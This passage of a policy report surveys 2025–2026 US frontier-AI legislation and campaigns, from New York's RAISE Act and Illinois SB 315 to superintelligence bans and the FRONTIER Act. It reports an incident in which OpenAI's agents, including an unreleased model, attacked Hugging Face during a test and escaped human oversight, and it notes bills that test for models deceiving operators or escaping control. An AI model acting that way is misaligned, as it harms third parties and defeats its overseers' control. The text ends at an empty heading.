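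New York took its definition of catastrophic risk from California, along with the contents of the safety framework and the release-day report. The new definition made the law slightly stricter by lowering the threshold from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' framework duties identical, but the sponsors won a change of wording, as City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how a company *handles* each risk, while a California framework must describe how it *approaches* the risk, so a vaguer description could satisfy California's law.

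The sponsors also won back the 72-hour deadline, though it now applies to California's narrower list of incidents. If Hochul had left the June text unchanged, it would have taken effect in March 2026, a few months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Under that text, OpenAI would have found it hard to argue that it had nothing to report, since its models had plainly acted on their own. It could still have disputed whether the attack made critical harm more likely. The final act uses California's definition of an incident, which officials there thought the attack did not meet.

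The biggest addition is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on large developers. The office can write rules, including new reporting requirements, without going back to the legislature. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement with the office and paid their share of its costs. The statement covers only matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the office has no power under the act to turn a developer away as unsafe. The requirement is therefore closer to the registration that Altman suggested in 2023 as an alternative to licensing. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, a small sum for a large developer.

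### What the sponsors and their allies said

On 12 December a group of New York parents, some of whom had lost children to what they called the harms of chatbots and social media, urged Hochul to sign the bill as the legislature had passed it. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, helped organise their letter. When Hochul signed the weaker deal a week later, the Tech Oversight Project called it "a key victory" and did not mention that the deal had dropped the bar on release.

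The sponsors also claimed a win. Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country," which was defensible on deadlines and fines but not on whistleblowers. Bores told City & State that the negotiations had shown SB 53 to be "merely a first step" and not the ceiling that some in the industry wanted. He was running for Congress, so he had an obvious reason to present the outcome as a success. Neither man said the ban on release had been a mistake.

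Gounardes and Bores may have made Hochul's proposal harder to resist by praising SB 53 when Newsom signed it in September. They said then that their own bill did the same "simple, crucial thing" (New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025)), and three months later they had to explain why New York should not simply copy California's law.

### Pressure from Washington

When the legislature voted in June, Congress was considering a large budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state rules written specifically for AI. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). An attempt to add a moratorium to the annual defence bill also failed. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws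 in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose AI laws were "onerous".

The timing makes it hard to attribute the rewrite to either the moratorium or the executive order. The New York legislature passed the strong version while the moratorium was still under consideration. Hochul proposed the weak version two days before the executive order, although Trump had already said the order was coming. The deal she reached after the order was stricter than her first proposal, and she presented the law as a response to federal inaction. The threat of a lawsuit may have made matching California's text more attractive, but she never gave that as a reason.

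### Campaign money

The industry applied pressure within New York through Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The super PAC and its affiliates promised to spend $100 million on the 2026 midterm elections, and Bores was the first target they named. Their first advertisement against him attacked the RAISE Act and appeared in the same week as Hochul's rewrite, many months before his primary.

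Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, the American Innovators Network, had spent more than $300,000 that year opposing AI regulation in New York. Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, found that the trade association Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway had both recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Conway also backed the super PAC, and Alexander suspected him of influencing Newsom's veto of SB 1047.

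One of Lapowsky's sources, who had read Governor Hochul's rewrite of the bill, said, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." This is weak evidence about her motives, because the source was anonymous and disliked the rewrite. Hochul's spokesperson replied that campaign donations have no effect on her decisions. Supporters of the bill had also given her money, and Bores held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for her campaign.

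### Whether Hochul had a better argument

When Hochul signed the bill, she justified the changes in a memorandum, writing that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). This is a fair complaint about the phrase "unreasonable risk". The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* had already objected that the attorney general would have extraordinary discretion to decide what the phrase meant. Critics of licensing had similarly argued that it would give officials too much discretion.

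Hochul may have removed the bar on release and the duty to use appropriate safeguards because they were vague. But vagueness can't explain why she proposed to cut the maximum fine for a first violation by 90%, lengthen a deadline from three days to fifteen and drop the rule on distilled models, because the June bill had set all of these out in exact numbers. Fear of official discretion also seems an unlikely motive for the rewrite, since the final act gives the new office more freedom to write rules than any California agency has under SB 53.

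The push for uniform state laws explains the rewrite better. Lobbyists had argued that state laws should match so companies know what to expect (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025), and Tech:NYC (2025) praised the final act mainly for aligning with California's. But Lapowsky's sources said Hochul had gone further than Tech:NYC asked, since the association preferred parts of the RAISE Act to SB 53. Uniformity is also a weak reason to pass a second law, because the largest developers already had to obey SB 53. An exact copy would mainly have let a second attorney general punish them for the same violations, and one source saw little difference between that and a veto.

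Pressure seems to explain most of the bill's weakening between June and December, and it probably came more from industry lobbying and Governor Hochul's bargaining position than from Washington. The bill would have died if Hochul had done nothing by the end of the year, so the sponsors could either accept a law built on California's or get none. They used the last ten days to win back what they could. No one outside Hochul's office can tell how much the campaign money added to ordinary lobbying. The episode is better evidence of what a governor would sign than of what safety advocates believed.

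The concessions did not end the opposition either. The American Innovators Network's *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* thanked Hochul for her amendments but still complained about a "growing patchwork" of state laws.

### Illinois restores the audit

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. He said Congress and the president should be passing similar laws, but many of them "are captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's RAISE Act, and its audit requirement takes effect a year later.

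Illinois's SB 315 closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the earlier laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its 72-hour deadline and its fines of $1 million and then $3 million match New York's. It also protects whistleblowers, which New York's act does not, and requires companies to give them confidential ways to report concerns. Like California's law, it stops local governments from making their own rules.

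The Illinois bill goes well beyond the California and New York laws in only one way, by requiring a yearly independent audit. Legislators in both of those states had put an audit in their bills and then removed it, in New York after what CSIS describes as fierce opposition. The Illinois Senate passed the bill 52 to 5, five months after Trump's executive order, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

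OpenAI's support is striking because its president was helping to fund the campaign against Bores, whose act had ended up without an audit. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the federal law that OpenAI proposed in June 2026 would include a yearly audit and displace the state laws on which it was based. That may explain the company's support, since a company that expects one national rule has less reason to fight the state laws that rule will be modelled on. An audit against a company's own framework also threatens a product launch much less than a legal ban on risky releases does. SB 315 did not revive that ban, and no governor has yet allowed one to take effect.

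## Bills and campaigns that kept asking for approval or a ban

Some legislators and advocates kept asking for much stricter rules than the states had enacted. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a Senate bill, S. 2938, that would make federal testing a condition of releasing a frontier model. Some campaigners thought even licensing was too weak and wanted governments to ban the development of superintelligence.

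### Federal testing before release

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained on more than 10^26 operations. The bill has no revenue threshold, so a start-up would have the same duties as Holt, the imaginary developer with ambiguous biological results. The department would run classified tests to estimate how likely a model is to escape control, deceive its operators or become an adversary's weapon. The bill's list of dangers also includes "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and labour markets, which would be much harder to test for.

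Holt would receive a formal report of the results. Even if the testers concluded that its model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, Holt could release the model the next morning, provided it had taken part in the testing and handed over everything the energy secretary had requested. S. 2938 would therefore not create a licence, because no official could refuse permission.

The secretary could still delay a release. The congressional bill does not define participation, and it does not limit how long tests may take or how long requests for material may continue. An official who disliked Holt could keep asking for data while its rival's launch approached. If Holt went ahead with its release anyway, it would risk a daily fine at least as large as SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

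Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) and Reason (2025) both described the bill as requiring government approval, which overstates what the text requires. Hawley promised "real transparency" in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), which understates what the bill would do. The most accurate description was in *Review* (2025), from the trade blog Chemical Facility Security News. It pointed out that the department would get no formal power to regulate developers, but that compulsory disclosure backed by such a fine would amount to regulation in practice and would certainly lead to more.

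Under the bill, the secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight and would then have to update it every year. Read literally, the bill requires the plan to recommend licensing, along with safety standards, certification and automated monitoring of AI hardware. The department would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. Congress would still have to enact any of this, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Hawley and Blumenthal had asked for a licensing regime outright in their 2023 framework. Like Newsom's experts, they now wanted the government to collect evidence first, but they still named licensing as part of what should follow.

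### Which safety groups supported the bill

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called S. 2938 "a serious attempt at creating transparency, accountability, and guardrails," according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. A member of the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), writing in a personal capacity in MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), called it "a great first step" and valued the precedent of making developers bear some cost for safety.

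The MIRI researcher's main complaint was that companies would not have to disclose anything before they trained a model or used it internally. The text may be a little stronger than that, because its duties apply to anyone who takes steps to start a large training run, so the secretary could arguably ask Holt for information that early. But Holt would not have to volunteer anything, and it could use the model internally without breaking the ban on deployment.

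The following spring, more groups endorsed a draft bill with a similar programme, Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. One section has the same headings as S. 2938, on compulsory participation, penalties and an evaluation programme. The AI Policy Network, the Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode AI endorsed the draft in April 2026, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026). The draft also covers child safety and copyright, so an endorsement doesn't prove that a group cared about the testing, though the AI Policy Network's director, Daniel Colson, did single out the testing.

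Encode's record is the most informative about the wider shift. In *Licensing For A Better Future* (2023), Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute declared "firm support" for a tiered federal licensing regime like the one Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed. Encode then sponsored SB 53, which had no approval requirement, and a few months later endorsed a federal draft with compulsory testing. Encode seems more likely to have been asking each legislature for what it might pass than to have decided that disclosure was enough.

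As of June 2026, the latest recorded action on S. 2938 was its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

### The statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, published the much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last at least until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it.

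The organisers cited risks ranging from mass unemployment and lost freedoms to human extinction. They also argued that superintelligence is unnecessary, because controllable tools built for particular problems could bring most of the benefits in medicine, energy and education. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed, as did Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Prince Harry and several evangelical leaders. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures.

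In a poll the institute released at the same time, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the existing lack of regulation (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." That doesn't follow from the 5% figure, because people who want more regulation or have no opinion don't necessarily oppose the race. The 64% figure is better evidence for his case.

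One signatory, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. On that reading it resembles an extremely demanding licence, though the signatories did not say who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, and licensing laws do not normally require applicants to show that the public wants the product. Tegmark seems to have had an approval agency in mind. When a debate host asked him how likely he thought catastrophe was, he began with what would happen if the country continued to have "nothing like the FDA for AI" (Shapira, in *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*).

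Dean Ball, his opponent in that debate, made the concentration objection on a global scale, arguing that governments could enforce the prohibition only through a worldwide organisation with essentially unchecked power. He also thought the condition about proving safety would block much existing research, and said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply been that nobody should ever build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory, who had assumed the drafters added the condition to win over people like Ball.

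Zvi Mowshowitz, another signatory, collected the replies in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Tegmark compared the statement to early demands to ban child labour, whose supporters didn't first have to define "child" or "labour." Ball reasonably answered that restricting child labour is far easier. Scott Alexander asked why even the global body Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Mowshowitz complained that Ball had offered no option other than that body or building superintelligence as soon as anyone could.

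Ball told Tegmark he suspected that none of the leading AI companies would release a model that seemed likely to threaten the American government. But OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, and one of them was unreleased, so good judgement about releases would not have prevented the attack.

### MIRI's case for an international halt

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would put such a prohibition into practice through a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would forbid training any new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in the state laws, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Holt's model exceeds the limit by a factor of 300. Even some relatively cheap models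 of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, would have been illegal to train.

Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms to make small training runs more dangerous over time, so the coalition would also forbid research that advances towards superintelligence. To check compliance, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely partly on whistleblowers. People could keep using the AI systems they already have.

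MIRI's researchers considered licensing, citing Anderljung and colleagues, and rejected it because nobody, "including regulators or an international standards body," knows how to make a superintelligent system reliably share human values. A licensing agency would therefore have no test that could show such a system was safe. Critics of licensing had also doubted that regulators could write good tests, but they concluded that the government should not block developers. The two sides disagree mainly about what happens if a developer proceeds without a valid test. MIRI expects everyone to die, while most critics expected harms that society could survive and learn from.

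The institute estimates that a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months if the United States paused alone, so the treaty has to be international. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up beneficial AI, cost industry a lot and create some routes to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more. They also admit that the political will does not exist, and offer the treaty as a goal governments could approach in stages.

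### ControlAI's licences and prohibitions

The campaign group ControlAI wants both licences and prohibitions. In *A Narrow Path* (2024), it proposed that countries immediately prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, then create international institutions to maintain the ban, and only then work on powerful AI that people can control. National regulators would run a licensing system and could stop training runs and permanently revoke licences. The plan depends on these regulators being independent of politicians, which is hard to imagine in China.

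ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a shorter brief for policymakers, explains how the licences might work. Holt would need a licence to train its model, and would have to submit plans for reducing risks and shutting the model down. The data centre would need another and would have to identify its customers. A company building a product on Holt's model would need a third, though the regulator would automatically approve products that did not make the model significantly more capable.

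Even with a licence, Holt could not build every system it could make a case for. ControlAI would forbid AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, AI without a safety case, and AI that escapes its designated environment. It would also forbid AI systems to improve or develop other AI systems. This would disrupt ordinary programming, since by 2025 some large technology companies said AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code.

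| Proposal | Training runs covered | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Over 10^26 FLOP | Disclosure |
| S. 2938 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Federal testing before release |
| ControlAI's regulator | Over 10^25 FLOP | Licence to train |
| MIRI's treaty, middle tier | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| MIRI's treaty, top tier | Over 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition |

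### Whether modest requests mislead the public

Many advocates of a halt also accuse their more moderate allies of hiding what they believe. In a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI entrepreneur Connor Leahy and a co-writer named Gabe said they kept meeting people who privately wanted to stop progress towards human-level AI, but publicly backed companies' voluntary safety policies because a halt seemed unachievable. They called this lying and argued that it hurt those who openly asked for a halt, because politicians could dismiss them as a fringe even within the safety community.

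A commenter replied that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't deny wanting $20. This is a good defense of people who support a disclosure law and openly call it inadequate, but it doesn't excuse people who hide that they want a stronger one.

MIRI's president, Nate Soares, wrote in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that he had advised friends drafting SB 1047 to be much more explicit about extinction. When Vice President JD Vance later said that regulation would entrench established companies, Soares took it as a sign that politicians saw the bill as regulatory capture of a normal industry. He thought this was natural, because people can often tell when someone is "being fishy," and a person who really expected AI to kill everyone would hardly ask for annual reports.

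Soares may be right that the concentration objection sounds more convincing when nobody has explained the danger a rule is meant to prevent. But more candour would not have satisfied Jeremy Howard, who feared licensing precisely because AI might become so powerful. Soares also described SB 1047 as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports. His complaint fits SB 53 better, since SB 1047 would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk.

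One of the friends who had helped write SB 1047 drew the opposite lesson from the veto, that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Events since then favour that view. California, New York and Illinois all enacted laws that don't ban risky releases, while S. 2938 stayed in committee. In Congress, however, the more modest, bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act is also stuck. Soares could also answer that passing a law by leaving out the main protection is not much of a victory.

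Soares cited the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, as evidence that candour works. They asked seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise. But none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would endorse it publicly. His friend thought the book's reception showed, at most, that bluntness worked in 2025, not that it would have worked when SB 1047 was written.

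A randomised trial by the Social Change Lab in March 2026 gives some reason to doubt that bluntness works on the public. The researchers had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that extinction moved them least, scoring 14 out of 100. But the trial measured what makes the public act, while Soares was mostly concerned with what officials take seriously. It also has no bearing on whether leaving extinction out is honest.

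Some safety researchers agreed with a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence but declined to sign it. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, co-written by the pseudonymous Ishual, responds to their objections. Some disliked the wording or felt unqualified to speak about policy, and others thought the safety community should save its "limited political capital," perhaps until after a catastrophe. The paper replies that silence also does harm, because the public takes it as a sign that experts are not worried. Advocates who stayed out of the ban campaigns may therefore still have favoured a ban.

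### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced that they would introduce a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, they argued that companies had broken their promise to stop if their models outpaced their safeguards. Sanders also cited the fear of concentrated power as a reason for the ban, saying that humanity's future "cannot be left in the hands of a handful of Big Tech oligarchs."

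Their bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had clear safety rules and a process for reviewing models. If Holt had not finished training, it would have to stop. After the pause, the review might work much like licensing, although the sponsors' summary does not say whether the agency would have to approve each model. People who broke the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty." The proposal went far beyond the binding standards that Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies requested that month.

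In *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Axios wrote that it was unclear how much support the proposed ban had, but thought Sanders saw an audience for much more aggressive policy. He and Bannon had already both opposed data centres.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence much more broadly than the Future of Life Institute does. Its definition includes any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," any AI that someone could easily modify to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition in S. 2938 is narrower because it requires such performance across *most* domains, along with autonomy and the potential for self-modification.

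Reason argued in November 2026 that the ban would criminalise today's AI. The summary's wording makes that a serious objection. The best models already match or beat most people at programming, mathematics and many kinds of written work, which a prosecutor could call a broad range. The summary does not specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, and that could decide whether a product with millions of users is legal. The new agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so a loose definition could force companies to delete models that people use every day.

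The sponsors could fix much of this by adopting the institute's definition, but then the ban would not cover systems that fall just short of that definition, which may build the first superintelligence. Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress.

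## The 2026 campaign for binding federal standards

On 16 September 2026, 13 days after Sanders and Casar announced their ban, 20 organisations wrote to the Senate's Republican majority leader, John Thune, and Democratic minority leader, Chuck Schumer. In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published, they made a less drastic request. They wanted the government to set safety standards that AI companies would have to meet, but did not ask for licences.

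Every sponsor of SB 1047 and SB 53, or its national affiliate, signed the letter: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Secure AI Project, Encode AI and Economic Security Project Action. The Future of Life Institute, which had called for licensing in 2023 and a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025, also signed. The five individual signatories included Daniel Kokotajlo, the New York assemblyman Alex Bores, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers consider even licensing too weak. Bourgon could sign because the letter described its requests as a minimum, so a signature doesn't show how much more a signatory wants.

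### The three demands

The signatories first asked Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies," to set mandatory and enforceable safety standards (ARI, 2026). Holt, the imaginary developer with ambiguous biological results, writes its own safety framework under SB 53 and must then follow it. Under the letter's proposal, a public body would decide how strong Holt's safeguards had to be. The signatories did not specify which body, what it should test or what should happen to a model that failed.

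Their second demand was mandatory, independent audits, including more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally." These audits would go beyond the one in Illinois, which mainly checks whether a company has followed its own framework. They would also cover the months in which Holt's engineers might use an unreleased model to build the next one.

Finally, they wanted Congress to set minimum standards that states could exceed, so that a weak federal law would not replace the stronger laws in California, New York and Illinois. ARI's own principles for a federal law are a little more flexible, as ARI would accept narrow preemption on certain conditions.

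The signatories credited AI companies with progress on voluntary transparency, but wrote that it "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. Read strictly, this criticism applies only to voluntary disclosure. But they also wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers could tell whether companies were keeping their own safety commitments. SB 53, which had been in force for more than eight months, was supposed to help with that. The signatories evidently thought the state laws were worth defending but not sufficient.

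The letter's stance on licensing is less clear, because the signatories left open how the government should enforce its standards. They may have avoided the word because some of them opposed licensing, or because the letter could include only what all 20 groups accepted.

### The incidents and whistleblowers behind the letter

The signatories based their case on "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and on several whistleblower accounts, but did not identify any of them. Their description of models that escaped human oversight and committed "cybersecurity crimes" fits the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part. OpenAI called that incident "unprecedented," according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The signatories also complained that companies had not been fully open about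 losing control of unreleased models.

The attack supports the demand about internal deployment, since it happened during a test. An audit might not have prevented it, because the models used a flaw nobody knew about.

The whistleblower accounts add less to the letter because it omits who came forward, from which company, and with what allegation. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that whistleblowers and chief executives were warning at the time of AI that improves itself beyond human control, and the signatories may have meant some of the same people. Oddly, whistleblower protection was not among the letter's three demands and appeared only as one of several other measures that deserved attention.

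### Reviews without a licensing law

The Trump administration was already influencing which models companies could release when the letter arrived. On 2 June the president had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of new frontier models. An earlier draft would have given the government access 90 days before release. The final order shortened this to 30 days and expressly rejected mandatory licensing, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026).

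Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict transfers of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October 2026, a Lawfare analysis critical of these reviews concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice.

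No law required a company to get permission, but one that had watched a competitor lose its best products for 19 days would hesitate to refuse a "voluntary" review. If Holt gave officials the full 30 days, it would have 12 days left before its rival's launch and still would not know which biological results might lead to an export order.

In August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Senate Democrats asked the administration to explain its oversight of AI. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) called that oversight unpredictable and the responses to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models "haphazard." Two days before the safety groups' letter, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT," and that the government already had tremendous power over the companies (Roll Call, *AI threats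 confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Critics of licensing had warned in 2023 about leaving such decisions to the judgment of whoever holds office.

The September letter did not mention these reviews. ARI's principles suggest that it objected less to the government's power than to how officials were using it. ARI argued that the government must provide independent checks on AI companies at first, because no private market for such checks exists yet. It also argued that the government must always keep the authority to act if private checks fail. Hawley took a similar view of the administration's testing. He told Roll Call he was glad that officials were doing some of it informally, but wanted "a little more process around it." He said his bill with Blumenthal, S. 2938, would provide that.

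### Who could stop a release

The main proposals of 2026 differ most in what happens when a test goes badly.

| Proposal | Who could stop a release | Grounds | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's Senate draft | The federal government | It judges the model unsafe | Talks stalled in September; no text published |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in July; revised summary in November |
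| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Department | The system could cause catastrophic harm | Introduced in July |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Nobody named; the developer waits 21 days | None | Introduced in July |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody | None | Company proposal |
| Anthropic's framework | The federal government | The model fails its tests | Company proposal |

#### The Senate draft

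Thune was negotiating the Senate draft with Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed these terms from a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and others close to the talks. Those sources said the extent of the government's power was still under discussion.

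This could mean pre-deployment approval or something much weaker. If Holt had to submit its model and wait for an answer, the draft would in effect require a licence. If Holt could release the model unless an official objected, the government would have a veto that it might seldom use. The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

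The draft went further than the safety groups' letter by including a power to block releases, which the letter had not explicitly requested. But the draft would also have overridden state AI laws, so it did not meet the groups' third demand.

#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act was the most detailed of the bills. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House in late July with four co-sponsors, two from each party. It grew out of the draft Great American AI Act, which they had published in June and which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought its preemption was so broad that passing it unchanged would do more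 harm than good.

The revised bill sorts developers of models above 10^26 operations by size. All would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. "Large" developers would also need a yearly audit and a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the "large" tier begins at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. The top tier begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

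Developers in the top tier would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security. The verifier would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, which is much harder to judge than whether the company had followed its own framework. The verifier would report at least every six months, and the company would have 14 days to say what it was doing about the recommendations. Under the bill's section on verification, a company would face a fine for not answering, but apparently not for an answer the verifier finds inadequate.

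The bill does not require developers to get permission for a release, but the commerce secretary could order a company to suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk." The bill defines that phrase broadly, as any present or impending catastrophic risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk is much like SB 53's, so a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties could be enough. If officials read Holt's ambiguous results pessimistically, they might think the planned release already qualified, though a court might give more weight to the word "imminent."

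Under *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the secretary could act on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving Holt notice and a chance to fix the problem. That first order could last 45 days, three days longer than the six weeks until Holt's rival launches. Holt could shorten it by asking for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. To keep the model off the market longer, the secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and be renewable only on a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost Holt $10 million a day. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless it stated otherwise, later models trained largely on its output.

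These limits address several complaints critics had made about licensing agencies. The secretary would have to give reasons, meet deadlines and defend the order in court, and if the secretary did nothing, the developer could proceed. The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so officials could not gradually extend the bill to small companies. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might have ruled out some of the summer's improvised interventions, though officials could still have cited another reason, such as espionage.

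Trahan also told a conference on 15 September that her bill would make Commerce responsible for AI safety, so that the public could follow the work, which would be harder if the national security agencies did it.

#### How the bill measures up to the letter

The FRONTIER Act meets the demand for mandatory audits. It also meets much of the demand for government standards, because it would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. It does not meet the demand about state laws. The sponsors narrowed the preemption after June, but the bill would still bar states from imposing duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and the sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. State attorneys general could sue under the federal law instead.

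This trade would probably strengthen regulation of the largest companies, since the federal rules are stricter than those of any state, but it could weaken regulation of slightly smaller ones. If Holt had spent only $700 million on AI development over three years, the FRONTIER Act would not require it to have a safety framework or an audit, and it would no longer have to write the framework that California now requires.

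ARI gave the bill a mixed review in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, objecting to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, called the bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, but still wanted improvements. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* praised the sponsors for tightening deadlines and dropping the June draft's sections on unrelated matters such as the workforce.

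#### Two other bills from July

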